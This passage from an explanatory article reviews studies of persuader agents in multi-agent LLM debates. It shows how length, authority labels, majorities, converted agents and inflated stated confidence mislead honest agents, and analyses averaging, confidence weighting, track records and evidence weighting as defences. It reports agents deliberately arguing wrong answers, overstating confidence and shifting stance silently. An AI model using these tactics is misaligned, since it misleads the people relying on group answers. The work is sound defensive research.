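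Wiesmeier and colleagues saw a similar pattern. Their leader was normally instructed to be concise. Without this instruction, it rejected the wrong answer in up to 87% of trials, perhaps because it was more likely to solve the problem itself before hearing the adviser. A leader running on o3-mini, a reasoning model, was never misled. The leader also gave way less often when it received only the physics question, without being told that it was part of a team. An agent may take an instruction to collaborate as a reason to agree.

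A rejection in this study means only that the leader's final answer differed from the adviser's. GPT-4o rejected the wrong suggestion every time but got the right answer in 62% of trials, so resisting persuasion and solving the problem are partly separate skills.

However, explicit reasoning does not reliably protect an agent from persuasion. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) used a reasoning model as the decision-maker and found it about as susceptible to groups of persuaders as the other models.

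### Long messages and early speakers

In human groups, people who talk a lot tend to gain influence regardless of the quality of what they say. Psychologists call this the dominant speaker effect, and Ko and colleagues attribute some of the losses they observed to a version of it.

In their experiments, one agent reads the opinions of five others in random order and makes the final decision. With one persuader among the five, lengthening its argument from one sentence to three paragraphs lowered accuracy on most tasks. On questions about social bias, Qwen2.5 7B lost 3 to 4 percentage points. The larger Qwen2.5 14B lost about 10 points when the passage contained enough information to settle the question, but almost nothing when the passage left it open.

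A longer argument usually makes more claims, so this experiment does not fully separate length from content. The padding test by Zhao and colleagues separates them by adding meaningless text, which increases length without adding content. Together, the two results make a good case that length itself has an effect. Zhao and colleagues also found that allowing longer messages usually increased persuasion, but not at every step.

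Neither experiment tests dominance in the sense of taking up most of a conversation. Ko and colleagues varied the length of one message in a single exchange, and Zhao and colleagues used only two participants. A persuader that spoke more often than the others over several rounds might have more influence, or might repeat itself to no effect.

The order of speakers also affected the engineering leader. With one honest and one misleading adviser, it never accepted the wrong answer when the honest adviser spoke first, but accepted it in 30% of trials when the misleading adviser did. With one honest and two misleading advisers, the rates were 0% and 26.7%. The direction of the effect is fairly consistent, but its size is uncertain. Wiesmeier and colleagues report two different rates for the pair with the misleading adviser first, 30% in one comparison and 46.7% in another.

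This finding may not apply to the standard debate protocol, where agents do not take turns speaking. Batra and colleagues moved an agent's own earlier response from after the other responses in the prompt to before them, and it made almost no difference.

### Signs of authority

Batra and colleagues tested the effect of authority by changing only the description of a message's author. They described the author as a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown record on similar questions. In a separate test, they labelled another agent's response as the receiving agent's own earlier answer.

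The table converts their results into the same ratio as before. A value of 2 means the change doubled the probability of the answer in the message relative to the competing answer.

| Change of label | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of the public → professor | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Poor record → strong record | 1.8 | 2.4 | 6.7 |
| Another agent's response → the reader's own | 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.7 |

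All three models gave more weight to a stated track record than to professional status. They gave less weight to a professor with a poor record than to an author with no description. Preferring a reliable source to a prestigious one is sensible, but the agents had no way to check the record. The prompt supplied these descriptions, and an agent might give less weight to a persuader that praised its own record.

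The engineering study covers authority among a wider range of tactics. Wiesmeier and colleagues sort their adviser's strategies into four classes:

- **Technical errors**, such as claiming that a formula applies only in certain conditions.
- **False authority or evidence**, such as citing an invented engineering standard or journal article.
- **Conversational manner**, from aggressive to kind or hesitant.
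- **Changes to the adviser's instructions**, such as letting it adapt to the leader's replies or offer several wrong solutions.

Only one of these strategies, offering several wrong solutions, appears in the paper's summary of significant effects. It backfired, and advisers that used it misled the leader in just 7% of trials.

Wiesmeier and colleagues also gave the advisers names or called them experts in fluid dynamics. Both labels made the leader more likely to accept the wrong answer when a misleading adviser spoke first. The researchers attribute this to greater credibility, but making the advisers anonymous had the same effect. When two of the three advisers were misleading and a misleading one spoke first, the leader accepted the wrong answer in 77% of trials with anonymous advisers and 26.7% with numbered ones. Credibility cannot explain both results, so the role of authority remains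 unclear.

An argument can also sound authoritative without any label. Ko and colleagues had three persuaders stress their credibility, present a formal logical case or appeal to emotion. None of these styles made the persuaders more effective against Qwen2.5 7B, but appeals to credibility and logic lowered the 14B version's accuracy in every MMLU-Pro category.

Ko and colleagues also found that persuaders running on larger models did more damage than those running on smaller ones, which they interpret as an effect of perceived expertise. But they chose model size as a stand-in for message quality, so better arguments would explain the result equally well. General ability also doesn't reliably predict persuasiveness. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on fairly easy questions, the strength of the persuader mattered much less than the weakness of the target. In one of Smith and colleagues' settings,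 Gemini 3.1 had an effect of 0.54 when it tried to persuade GPT-5.4 Mini, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no measurable effect.

### An apparent majority

To study conformity, Ko and colleagues varied the number of persuaders among the five advisers from none to five. Most models stayed fairly accurate with one or two persuaders, but accuracy collapsed at three, when persuaders became the majority. Gemma 3 12B scored below 10% when all five argued for a wrong answer. Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy declined steadily from the first persuader onwards.

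The sharp drop at three suggests that the agents respond to majorities. But each extra persuader also replaced an honest adviser and brought another argument, so the number of votes was not the only thing that changed. A careful reader who believed the advisers were honest and independent would also lean towards an answer that three of the five supported. The agent making the decision had not given its own answer beforehand, so the experiment shows that accuracy fell, but not that the agent abandoned an answer it had stated.

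In the engineering study, two misleading advisers were less successful than one, perhaps because they supported each other too obviously.

A lone persuader starts in the minority, so conformity should protect the group at first if the honest agents agree on the right answer. Batra and colleagues looked at debates that began with a two-to-one split and ended in unanimity. In 73% to 83% of them, depending on the model, the group settled on the initial majority's answer. A persuader facing two correct agents must therefore convert one of them by means other than conformity. Once it does, conformity adds to the pressure on the remaining honest agent, which is now outnumbered.

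### Repetition by converted agents

Once an agent is converted, it also argues the persuader's case. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) tries to measure how much influence spreads through such agents. The researchers placed language models in simulated social networks of 18 to 42 agents, which could post, comment, like and share over ten rounds. Either one persuader promoted a policy statement or two persuaders took opposite sides. The full study comprised 4,400 runs on four models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

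After each round, the researchers asked each of the other agents how much it agreed with the statement and computed a score between 0 and 1 from the probabilities of its possible replies. The statements were matters of opinion, so a change in the score is a change of stance and not necessarily a mistake.

The researchers counted how often each agent saw a persuader's own posts and how often it saw the same position relayed by an agent with no instruction to persuade. With two opposing persuaders, seeing a persuader's own posts predicted movement towards that persuader on all four models. Over a run with about 50 such exposures per side, the predicted movement added up to between 0.16 and 0.32 on the scale. Relays were more weakly associated with movement, most clearly for the persuader opposing the statement, where the association added up to between 0.015 and 0.053. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, however,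 a single relay of that persuader's position was associated with as large a shift as one of the persuader's own posts.

With one persuader, neither kind of exposure was consistently associated with an agent's next change in stance. Yet many agents moved towards the persuader, including 69% to 83% of those in the less densely connected networks. So in this setting, which is the most like a debate with one persuader, the number of messages an agent saw does not explain why it moved. The researchers did not assign exposures at random, and they describe their results as associations rather than causal effects.

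Longer debates show how completely agents can converge. Batra and colleagues ran some of theirs for twelve rounds and calculated how many independent voters the three agents were worth, using the formula

n = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the agents' correctness. If their errors are unrelated, ρ is 0 and the group is worth three voters. If they are always right or wrong together, ρ is 1 and the group is worth one. On questions where the agents had disagreed at first, twelve rounds of debate left the group worth 1.02 to 1.07 voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after twelve rounds of reflection. Even in three-round debates, all three agents agreed on a wrong answer more often than after reflection, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points.

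Repetition could produce this convergence, but so could the strength of the original arguments. In the relabelling test, agents gave a response more weight when the prompt presented it as their own, which may also help explain why conversions last. Once an agent has switched, its latest response argues for the wrong answer, so the weight it gives its own words helps the persuader. This would fit the finding by Amayuelas and colleagues that honest agents did not switch back, even after nine rounds.

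When Zhao and colleagues passed persuasive messages along chains of agents, the agents in the middle sometimes strengthened the persuasion and sometimes weakened it. The effect depended on the kind of question and on whether the agents used explicit reasoning.

### Convincing reasoning from inaccurate agents

An agent can mislead the others without having a hidden goal. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, three models from different families diagnosed plant diseases from photographs of leaves. Each model saw the others' names, diagnoses and reasoning. Any model that changed its diagnosis had to name the model that influenced it and describe new visual evidence.

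Models with better-rated reasoning were not always more accurate on this task. Before the debates, the researchers tested seven models separately and had GPT-5, which took no part in the debates, rate their reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 was rated higher than Qwen3.5-9B (6.17 against 5.86 out of 10), but it identified both crop and disease correctly in 12.1% of cases, compared with 18.4% for Qwen. An agent that chose between these two by the quality of their reasoning would follow the less accurate one.

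When an agent says which other agent influenced it, its account may not match the real cause of its decision. The early forced choices in Batra and colleagues' experiment show that an agent can settle on an answer first and explain it afterwards. An agent could likewise satisfy the rule about new visual evidence by finding a detail that supports a diagnosis it has already adopted.

Agents may also change position without saying so. In the simulated social networks, only 0.18% of messages from the agents under persuasion announced a reversal, and 12.4% softened an earlier view. Regular measurements of the agents' stances showed much more change than the messages did. Someone reading only the transcript would miss many of these changes and might misjudge the reasons for others.

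### Which causes have experiments isolated?

The evidence is strongest for length, stated track record and authorship, because researchers varied each of these while keeping the argument the same. The wording of the argument also has a clear effect in full debates, but no one has established which features of a trained persuader's messages make them persuasive. Speaking order had an effect in one small engineering study that used a different protocol.

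The evidence for conformity is less clear, because the experiments that added supporters to the wrong side also added arguments. The evidence that repetition by converted agents sways others consists of associations and transcripts, such as that of the buffer-overflow debate. None of these studies tested this effect directly by hiding the converted agents' messages from the remaining honest agents while still showing them the persuader's.

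Most of the controlled tests used small or older models, and those on length and authority didn't use full debates with a persuader. They identify factors that can sway an agent, but they don't show how much each contributed when the honest agents in Ju and colleagues' debates gave up most of their correct answers.

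## Why do averaging and confidence weighting fail against a persuader?

An operator who can't make honest agents harder to persuade can still change how the system combines their answers. Two options are averaging and weighting by confidence, but both use numbers that the agents supply, and a persuader can supply any number that helps its target answer. Averaging is meant to limit the effect of one extreme opinion among several moderate ones. Confidence weighting seems better still, because an agent that knows the subject should count for more than one that is guessing.

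### An agent that never moves

In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot described a model of how a group comes to agree. Each member holds a belief, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. In every round, each member replaces its belief with a weighted average of all the members' beliefs, including its own. Under mild conditions the beliefs converge on a single value.

Suppose one member is a persuader that always reports a belief of 0 in the correct answer and never updates. The honest agents all start with the same belief b and give the persuader a weight of w. The rest of their weight goes to one another, so after one round each of them holds (1 − w)b, and after t rounds each holds

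(1 − w)^t × b.

The table shows the honest agents' belief when they start at 0.8. Each round is one exchange of arguments.

| Round | w = 1/4 (equal weights, four agents) | w = 1/10 (equal weights, ten agents) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.47 |

The honest agents favour the wrong answer by the second round in the group of four and by the fifth in the group of ten. However small w is, their belief in the correct answer keeps falling towards zero as long as the debate continues, though adding agents slows the fall. Amayuelas and colleagues saw effects in the same directions when they varied the numbers of agents and rounds.

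The persuader does damage more by never changing its position than by starting from an extreme one. Suppose the fourth agent is merely mistaken and starts at 0 but averages like the others. After one round all four agents hold 0.60, and they stay there. The mistake lowers the other three agents' belief by 20 points once, whereas a persuader that stays at 0 cuts it by a quarter every round.

Language models differ from this model, which averages numbers, in ways that can help or hurt the persuader. An agent usually names one answer and may switch to another in a single step, as many of the agents studied by Batra and colleagues did before writing any reasoning.

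The size of the group does not determine the persuader's weight either. In the four-agent debates of Ju and colleagues, an equal share would be 0.25. If accuracy shrank by the same factor in each of two exchanges, their trained persuader had a weight of about 0.39 and the untrained one about 0.06. These estimates are crude because they treat accuracy as if it were belief, but they suggest that the persuader's skill matters more than its share of the group.

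Honest agents can also go back to the question, which DeGroot's averagers cannot. Suppose that in every round an honest agent puts a share a of its weight on its own original working and divides the rest as before. Its belief then settles at

a × b / (1 − (1 − a)(1 − w))

instead of falling to zero. With b = 0.8 and w = 1/4, an agent that puts 20% of its weight on its original working ends at 0.40, and one that puts 50% on it ends at 0.64. To stay above one half, it needs about 30%. This fits the finding that agents resist better when they do their own working. The protection lasts only as long as the agent keeps that working, though, and a converted agent has replaced it with reasons for the wrong answer.

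### Does honest debate pull the group back?

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) argue in *Debate or Vote* that plain debate does not tend to move agents towards the truth. If it did, discussion among honest agents might offset a persuader's constant pressure.

In their mathematical model, each agent keeps a count for every possible answer. Its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total, and it picks what to say at random, using those shares as probabilities. After each round, it adds one to the matching count for every answer it saw in that round, including its own.

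Suppose four identical honest agents each have a tally of 4 for the correct answer and 1 for a wrong one, which is a belief of 0.8. On average, 3.2 of their four answers will be correct. Adding the four answers to an agent's tally gives an expected 7.2 out of 9 for the correct answer, which is 0.8 again. The belief can rise or fall in a particular debate, but its average over many debates doesn't change. Mathematicians call this a martingale. Choi and colleagues prove that an agent's belief behaves this way whenever the average belief of the agents it listens to equals its own.

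A persuader violates that condition. If it replaces one of the four agents and always gives the wrong answer, the expected number of correct answers drops to 2.4, and the honest agents' expected belief falls to 6.4 out of 9, or 0.71. After two more rounds it is 0.62. Belief falls more slowly than in DeGroot's model because each new round counts for less as the tallies grow, and it drops below one half only in the tenth round. But the honest agents' discussion does not offset the fall, because it does not raise their expected belief.

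Experiments without a persuader fit the theorem fairly well. Choi and colleagues had five agents answer seven sets of questions, and the average accuracy of the individual agents stayed almost flat from round to round. A simple vote on the first answers beat every form of debate they tried on average:

| Model | One agent | Best debate design | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
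| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

Du and colleagues found that debate beat voting, but they used an older model. The results also vary by task. On a set of medical questions, agents assigned different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, reached 84% accuracy by debating and 82% by voting.

The theorem describes agents that count answers and ignore reasons. A model that can recognise a good argument could do better, and in some debates every agent starts out wrong but the group ends up right. The flat averages suggest that agents giving up correct answers roughly cancel out these corrections.

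Choi and colleagues also tested versions of debate in which agents were less likely to abandon correct answers. In one, an agent that had given the correct answer kept it for the rest of the debate. After five rounds, Qwen's average accuracy was 82.9%, compared with 70.8% in the ordinary debate. This version requires an answer key, so it shows only how much accuracy could be gained. In a practical version, agents kept any answer that matched the majority, and accuracy reached 75.2%, still below the simple vote. Against a persuader, that rule would protect a correct majority at the start, but it would equally protect the persuader's target answer once a majority had adopted it.

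### Combining beliefs once

An operator can avoid the repeated losses by combining the agents' reported beliefs only once. Suppose a question has two possible answers. Three honest agents each give the correct answer a probability of 0.65, and the persuader gives it 0.01.

The simplest method is the mean, which statisticians call a linear pool. It gives (0.65 + 0.65 + 0.65 + 0.01) / 4 = 0.49, so one agent has narrowly tipped the group to the wrong answer. A logarithmic pool instead converts each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), averages the logarithms of the odds, and converts the result back to a probability. The honest agents' log-odds are 0.62 each and the persuader's are −4.60, so the average is −0.68, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.34.

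Averaging limits the effect of exaggeration. A persuader that reports 0 instead of 0.01 leaves the mean at 0.49. With a logarithmic pool, however, a report of 0.0001 lowers the group's probability to 0.14, and a report of exactly 0 makes it 0 whatever the honest agents believe.

Some systems add up log-odds instead of averaging them, which treats each agent as a separate source of evidence. If two agents both assign a probability of 0.65 to the same answer, the combined probability is 0.78, which is too high if one agent partly repeats the other. Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, tested this method with 30 pairs of cooperating models and found that the combined probabilities were overconfident. They corrected this by multiplying the total log-odds by a discount between 0 and 1, which they fitted on questions with known answers.

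That discount makes the stated probability more reliable but doesn't change which answer the system picks. In the group with the persuader, adding the log-odds gives the correct answer a probability of 0.06, and halving the total raises it to 0.20. A discount that applies equally to everyone can't raise it above one half, because it shrinks the honest agents' evidence by the same factor as the persuader's.

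The median handles the original example much better. It is the midpoint between the second and third of the four ordered reports, 0.65, and the persuader can't change it by reporting a more extreme number. But the persuader can change it by converting other agents. The next table assumes that each converted agent lowers its probability for the correct answer to 0.10.

| Converted agents | Mean | Logarithmic pool | Median |
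|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

One conversion is enough to bring the median below one half. In a group of five, with four honest agents, it would take two. The median works as long as most of the reports are sound, whatever the others contain, so it is a good defence against a faulty sensor, which can send a wild reading but can't change the other sensors' readings. But a persuader can turn sound reports into unsound ones before the system takes the median.

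### Votes weighted by stated confidence

A confidence-weighted vote adds up the agents' stated confidence in each answer and picks the answer with the largest total. If three honest agents state 0.65 for the correct answer and the persuader states 0.99 for its target answer, the correct answer wins by 1.95 to 0.99. If one honest agent then switches to the target answer and states 0.90, that answer wins by 1.89 to 1.30.

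An unweighted vote would have been tied at two each, so the weights turn a tie into a loss. Any confidence above 0.31 from the convert would be enough to cause this loss. If the convert states 0.90, the two remaining honest agents can win only by stating about 0.95 each.

Some evidence suggests that confidence weighting helps when there is no persuader. Chen, Saha and Bansal (2023), in *ReConcile*, had ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2 discuss questions for up to three rounds. Each model saw the others' answers, explanations and stated confidence, and a weighted vote decided the group's answer. On yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, the weighted vote was right 79.0% of the time, compared with 77.1% for an unweighted vote and 74.7% for the most confident model's answer. With samples of 100 questions, a two-point difference is weak evidence. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) still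 includes prompts for this method, in which the agents rate their own confidence.

The weights in this method are not the stated numbers themselves. Language models state high confidence almost regardless of whether they are right, so Chen and colleagues rescale it to spread the values out:

| Stated confidence | Weight of the vote |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 to just under 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 to just under 0.9 | 0.5 |
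| Above 0.6 and under 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 or less | 0.1 |

This correction is sensible for honest but overconfident models, and it brought confidence closer to accuracy. It makes matters worse in the group with a persuader. Three honest agents with a stated confidence of 0.65 have a combined weight of 0.9, while a persuader that states 1.0 has a weight of 1.0 and wins without convincing any of them.

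#### How sure is an agent that has just been persuaded?

The example of the convert at 0.90 assumes that agents are confident in the answers they adopt from others. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) prints an exchange in which this happens. Five agents consider what phase the Moon is in if it sets at noon, and at first none of them states a confidence above 3 out of 10. One agent then changes its answer from full moon to third quarter, the answer of a colleague that had stated a confidence of 2, and raises its own confidence to 8. The new answer is correct, but the agent's explanation misreports which answer the colleague had given.

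Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, measured the confidence of misled models more systematically. They used a judge instead of a debating group. One agent receives the correct answer to a TruthfulQA question and explains it neutrally. Another receives a wrong answer and defends it forcefully, without admitting any doubt. The judge reads both texts once, in random order, then picks an answer and rates its confidence from 1 to 5. All three roles run on the same model. They tested five open models with 3 to 14 billion weights, and set word limits from 30 to 300.

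The basic measure is the persuasion override rate, the share of questions on which the judge picks the wrong answer. The confidence-weighted version gives more weight to errors that the judge makes with conviction:

CW-POR = (sum of the judge's confidence over its wrong choices) / (sum of its confidence over all choices)

The confidence for each question is the judge's rating divided by 5, multiplied by the probability that the model assigns to its preferred choice when the researchers compare the two possible final answers. For example, a rating of 4 and a probability of 0.92 give a confidence of 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.736.

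Suppose a judge gets three questions out of ten wrong. If its confidence is always the same, its plain and confidence-weighted error rates are both 30%. If its confidence is 0.9 when it is wrong and 0.5 when it is right, the weighted rate rises to 44%. If those two values are swapped, the weighted rate falls to 19%. A weighted rate above the plain one means the judge was more confident, on average, in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

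The results partly support confidence weighting. The models usually assigned higher probabilities to their right choices than to their wrong ones, and tended to rate the right ones higher too. But Phi-4, one of the two largest models, still rated its wrong choices fairly highly. In a group of listeners like Phi-4, the ratings used to weight the votes would give little sign that a persuader had misled them.

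Most models had their lowest weighted rate when the text was 90 to 120 words long, and their rates diverged at greater lengths. Most also had higher rates on the TruthfulQA questions that were not designed to be tricky. Agarwal and Khanna suggest that the judge may scrutinise ordinary-looking questions less.

The judge saw one exchange with no rebuttal, so the experiment doesn't show how confidence develops over a debate. Only the wrong side had instructions to be forceful, which means the experiment can't separate the effect of style from that of content. It also didn't measure how the judge would answer without any arguments, so a judge that would have repeated a misconception anyway would count as persuaded. The weighted rate can hide changes in how often the judge errs, because a few confident errors can give the same rate as many hesitant ones.

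### The best case for confidence

These failures might come from poor confidence estimates rather than from weighting itself. Researchers have tried to improve the estimates by measuring confidence instead of asking agents for it, and by training agents to state it accurately.

*DebUnc* (Yoffe, Amayuelas and Wang, 2024) took the first approach. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing it according to the probabilities of the possible tokens. If the probability is concentrated on one token, the model's uncertainty is low. *DebUnc* averaged this uncertainty over each response and passed it to the other agents, either as a number in the prompt or by adjusting their attention so that they drew more on the responses of confident agents.

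Measured confidence improved accuracy only slightly. Across five tests with three agents running on Mistral-7B, standard debate was right 53% of the time, and the best version with measured confidence was right 55% of the time. Yoffe and colleagues also simulated a perfect measure, which was high for every correct response and low for every wrong one. Accuracy rose to 67% when this measure controlled the agents' attention, but only to 57% when the agents read it in the prompt. Better information about who is right could therefore help a lot, but agents made little use of it when it was just a number in the prompt.

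Measuring an agent's confidence from its model's internal probabilities prevents a persuader from just claiming to be 99% sure. But the operator needs access to those probabilities, and an agent that belongs to another organisation may not reveal them. The measure also captures how predictable the wording is, so an agent ordered to argue for option B may score as highly confident because it has little uncertainty about writing "B". Any defence that gives more weight to confident agents, such as CP-WBFT, has to account for agents that are certain what to write but wrong about the answer.

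#### A theorem for honest agents

The second approach has a mathematical argument in its favour. Zhu and colleagues make one change to the tally model in *Debate or Vote*. When an agent sees an answer, it adds the answer's stated confidence to the tally instead of adding 1. An answer given with confidence 0.9 therefore counts three times as much as an answer given with confidence 0.3.

Their theorem assumes that every agent hears every other agent, that all agents have the same belief in the correct answer, and that confidence goes with correctness. The last assumption has a precise form. For each agent, take its accuracy after weighting its answers by confidence, and compare it with its ordinary accuracy:

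(expected confidence placed on correct answers) / (expected confidence placed on all answers) ≥ probability of a correct answer

The condition holds, for example, if an agent is right 65% of the time and 70% of its total confidence falls on correct answers. Under these assumptions, the expected belief in the correct answer never falls from one round to the next and sometimes rises.

An agent's new belief in the correct answer is a mixture of its old belief and the share of the group's latest confidence that went to that answer. If that share is larger than the old belief on average, the new belief should be larger too. This inference is not fully proved, because it treats the average of a ratio as the ratio of two averages. That is a good approximation when a round adds little to the existing tallies, but it isn't true in general.

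Tests without a persuader support the idea. Zhu and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to state confidence that matched their accuracy and to take account of one another's confidence. Training reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 22 to 15 percentage points for Qwen and from 26 to 17 for Llama. On all six sets of questions, the trained Qwen agents beat ordinary debate, by 1 to 8 points, and a simple vote, by 0.2 to 3.1 points. So calibrated confidence can give an honest debate some of the improvement that plain debate lacks.

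#### The assumption that a persuader breaks

A persuader violates the assumption that all agents have the same belief in the correct answer. The proof uses this assumption to extend the condition that confidence goes with correctness from each agent to the whole group. A persuader that is always wrong still meets the condition individually, because its accuracy is 0 with or without weighting by confidence. But the group's total now depends on how much weight the persuader has, which its stated confidence determines.

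Suppose three honest agents are right 65% of the time and state an average confidence of 0.65, with 70% of their total confidence on correct answers. Without a persuader, the correct answer's expected share of confidence is 0.70, so belief rises from 0.65. A persuader that states 0.99 confidence in a wrong answer holds 0.99 / (1.95 + 0.99) = 34% of the group's total confidence. This reduces the correct answer's share to 0.66 × 0.70 = 0.46, and belief falls. Counting each answer equally would give a share of 0.49. Confidence weighting does worse here because the persuader gains more from overstating its confidence than the honest agents gain from reporting theirs well.

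Belief would hold steady only if the persuader stated a confidence of 0.15 or less. A calibrated agent that knew its answer was wrong would state 0, but calibration requires an agent to try to report how likely it is to be right. The training that Zhu and colleagues describe encourages honest agents to do this, but it has no effect on an agent that somebody else trained for another purpose.

Even honest agents' confidence is not always informative. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline based only on the number of steps taken. These tasks were not debates, and training may make confidence more informative, but the theorem's condition needs testing for each model and task.

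### Weighting by track record

A system can judge an agent by how often it has been right before, rather than by what it says about itself. Elahi and colleagues do a basic version of this by adjusting each model's confidence with a correction fitted on questions with known answers. If a persuader had answered all of those questions wrongly with a stated confidence of 0.99, the correction would reduce its next 0.99 to nearly zero.

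Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Remember and Reweight*, build a more detailed record. Each agent stores past debates, including what every participant said and whether it was right. When a new debate reaches a similar state, the agent retrieves the closest cases and scores each colleague:

score = (sum of similarity over the cases where the colleague was right) / (sum of similarity over all retrieved cases)

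Similarity here means how closely the colleague's current response resembles its response in the past case. If an agent retrieves three cases with similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and the colleague was right only in the second, the score is 0.6 / 2.0 = 0.30. The system marks responses that score below 0.45 as low confidence and those above 0.55 as high confidence, and leaves the rest unmarked.

An agent's track record is a better basis for trust than its stated confidence, because a persuader can't raise its score by claiming to be sure. If it argues for wrong answers in every debate, its score goes to zero. The labels will probably have some effect, since stated track records swayed the agents in Batra and colleagues' tests.

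The method requires the outcomes of past debates, whether from an answer key, a program that checks solutions, or the result of running code. For the questions where people most want a second opinion, such as a legal judgement or a difficult diagnosis, that information may arrive late or never. The method also relies on agents behaving now as they did in the past. A persuader whose owner cares about one product or one contract may have no reason to mislead the group on anything else, and its record would then be as good as any honest agent's.

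Jin and colleagues designed their method for a different problem, in which several honest agents share the same misconception. They prove that if m agents share a wrong answer and each has a weight α below 1, the pull towards that answer grows in proportion to α × m instead of m, so lower weights weaken the pull but don't remove it. The benefit also depends on those agents having poor records, which an honest agent that a persuader has just converted probably doesn't have.

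In the voting example, suppose a good record system cuts the persuader's weight to a tenth, from 0.99 to 0.10. After one conversion at 0.90, the correct answer, which lost before, now wins by 1.30 to 1.00. After a second conversion, it loses by 0.65 to 1.90. Almost all the weight behind the target answer then comes from two agents with good records who are repeating the persuader's argument, even though the system had already cut the persuader's own weight.

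## How would weighting by independent evidence work, and why should it resist steering?

Majority votes, confidence weights and track records give weight to agents, so when an agent switches answers, its weight moves to the new answer. Weighting by independent evidence gives weight to the evidence instead. The agents still argue and may still change their minds, but the group's answer depends on which separate pieces of evidence they brought in and how strongly each one favours an answer. An argument that three agents repeat therefore counts only once.

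### Adding up evidence

The rule for weighing evidence comes from Bayes' theorem. Take a question with two possible answers, A and B, and call a piece of evidence E. The theorem gives the probability of A once E is known:

P(A | E) = P(E | A) × P(A) / P(E)

The same equation holds with B in place of A. Dividing the first equation by the second removes P(E) and leaves

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(E | A) / P(E | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

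The last term is the odds of A against B before the evidence, and the left-hand side is the odds afterwards. The middle term is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if A is true than if B is. Suppose a search finds a passage supporting A in 60% of cases where A is true and 20% of cases where B is. The ratio is 3, so finding such a passage moves a group from even odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75 that A is true. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

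When a second piece of evidence F arrives, the group already has E, so F's ratio has to take E into account:

P(E and F | A) / P(E and F | B) = [P(E | A) / P(E | B)] × [P(F | A, E) / P(F | B, E)]

If E and F are independent given the true answer, then E makes no difference to the probability of F, and the last term is simply F's own likelihood ratio. The ratios multiply, which means that their logarithms add:

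new log-odds = old log-odds + log(ratio of E) + log(ratio of F)

If F is an exact copy of E, F is certain to appear once E has, whichever answer is true. The last term is then 1 divided by 1, and its logarithm is 0, so the copy adds nothing, and neither do any further copies.

The condition "given the true answer" matters because two honest agents that are usually right will usually agree, even if neither copies the other. Their independence depends on whether their mistakes are related. Two agents that read the same faulty web page will make the same mistake, so the second report adds little to the first.

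### What is an unchecked assertion worth?

The same rule applies when the evidence is an agent's statement that the answer is B. An honest agent that is right 80% of the time makes this statement in 80% of cases where B is true and 20% of cases where A is true, so the ratio in favour of B is 4. A persuader whose owner wants B makes the statement every time, whichever answer is true, so its ratio is 1 however well it argues.

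The group doesn't know which kind of sender it is dealing with. If q is the probability that the sender is a persuader, the ratio is

(0.8 × (1 − q) + q) / (0.2 × (1 − q) + q)

| Probability that the sender is a persuader | Says B when B is true | Says B when A is true | Likelihood ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 4.0 |
| 0.25 | 85% | 40% | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |

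An operator would use 0.25 for each member of a group of four that contained one unidentified persuader.

Expertise can't make up for this suspicion. For any sender, the ratio for an unchecked assertion can't exceed 1/q, its value if honest agents were never wrong. This limit is 4 when q is 0.25 and 2 when q is 0.5. Suspicion lowers the ratio more on a question with four options, where an honest agent's mistakes are spread over three wrong answers. An honest agent's statement then favours B over any particular rival by 12 to 1, but a one-in-four chance that the sender is a persuader reduces this to 2.8 to 1.

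These figures assume that a persuader would argue for B whatever the truth, as it might if its owner wanted a particular product approved. If the group can't tell which of two answers a persuader would favour, the ratio at q = 0.25 rises slightly to 2.6. In the experiments, though, the researchers always gave the persuader a wrong answer to defend. Support for B from such a persuader is evidence against B, so the ratio at q = 0.25 drops to 1.5.

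The formula also covers honest agents that copy others. Suppose one agent has already answered B, and a second agent copies other agents with probability c and otherwise works out its own answer. Replacing q with c gives the value of the second agent's agreement, which is 1.5 if it copies half the time and 1 if it always copies. A persuaded agent that only repeats the persuader's answer therefore gives the group as little evidence as the persuader does.

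### One debate, counted three ways

Suppose five agents debate a question with two answers, A and B, with even prior odds. Two honest agents have each consulted a separate source, and each source favours A with a likelihood ratio of 3. The persuader argues for B. The other two honest agents have found no evidence of their own and adopt the persuader's argument. The group gives that argument a likelihood ratio of 4, as it would a statement from an honest agent that is right 80% of the time.

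| How the group counts | Weight for A | Weight for B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
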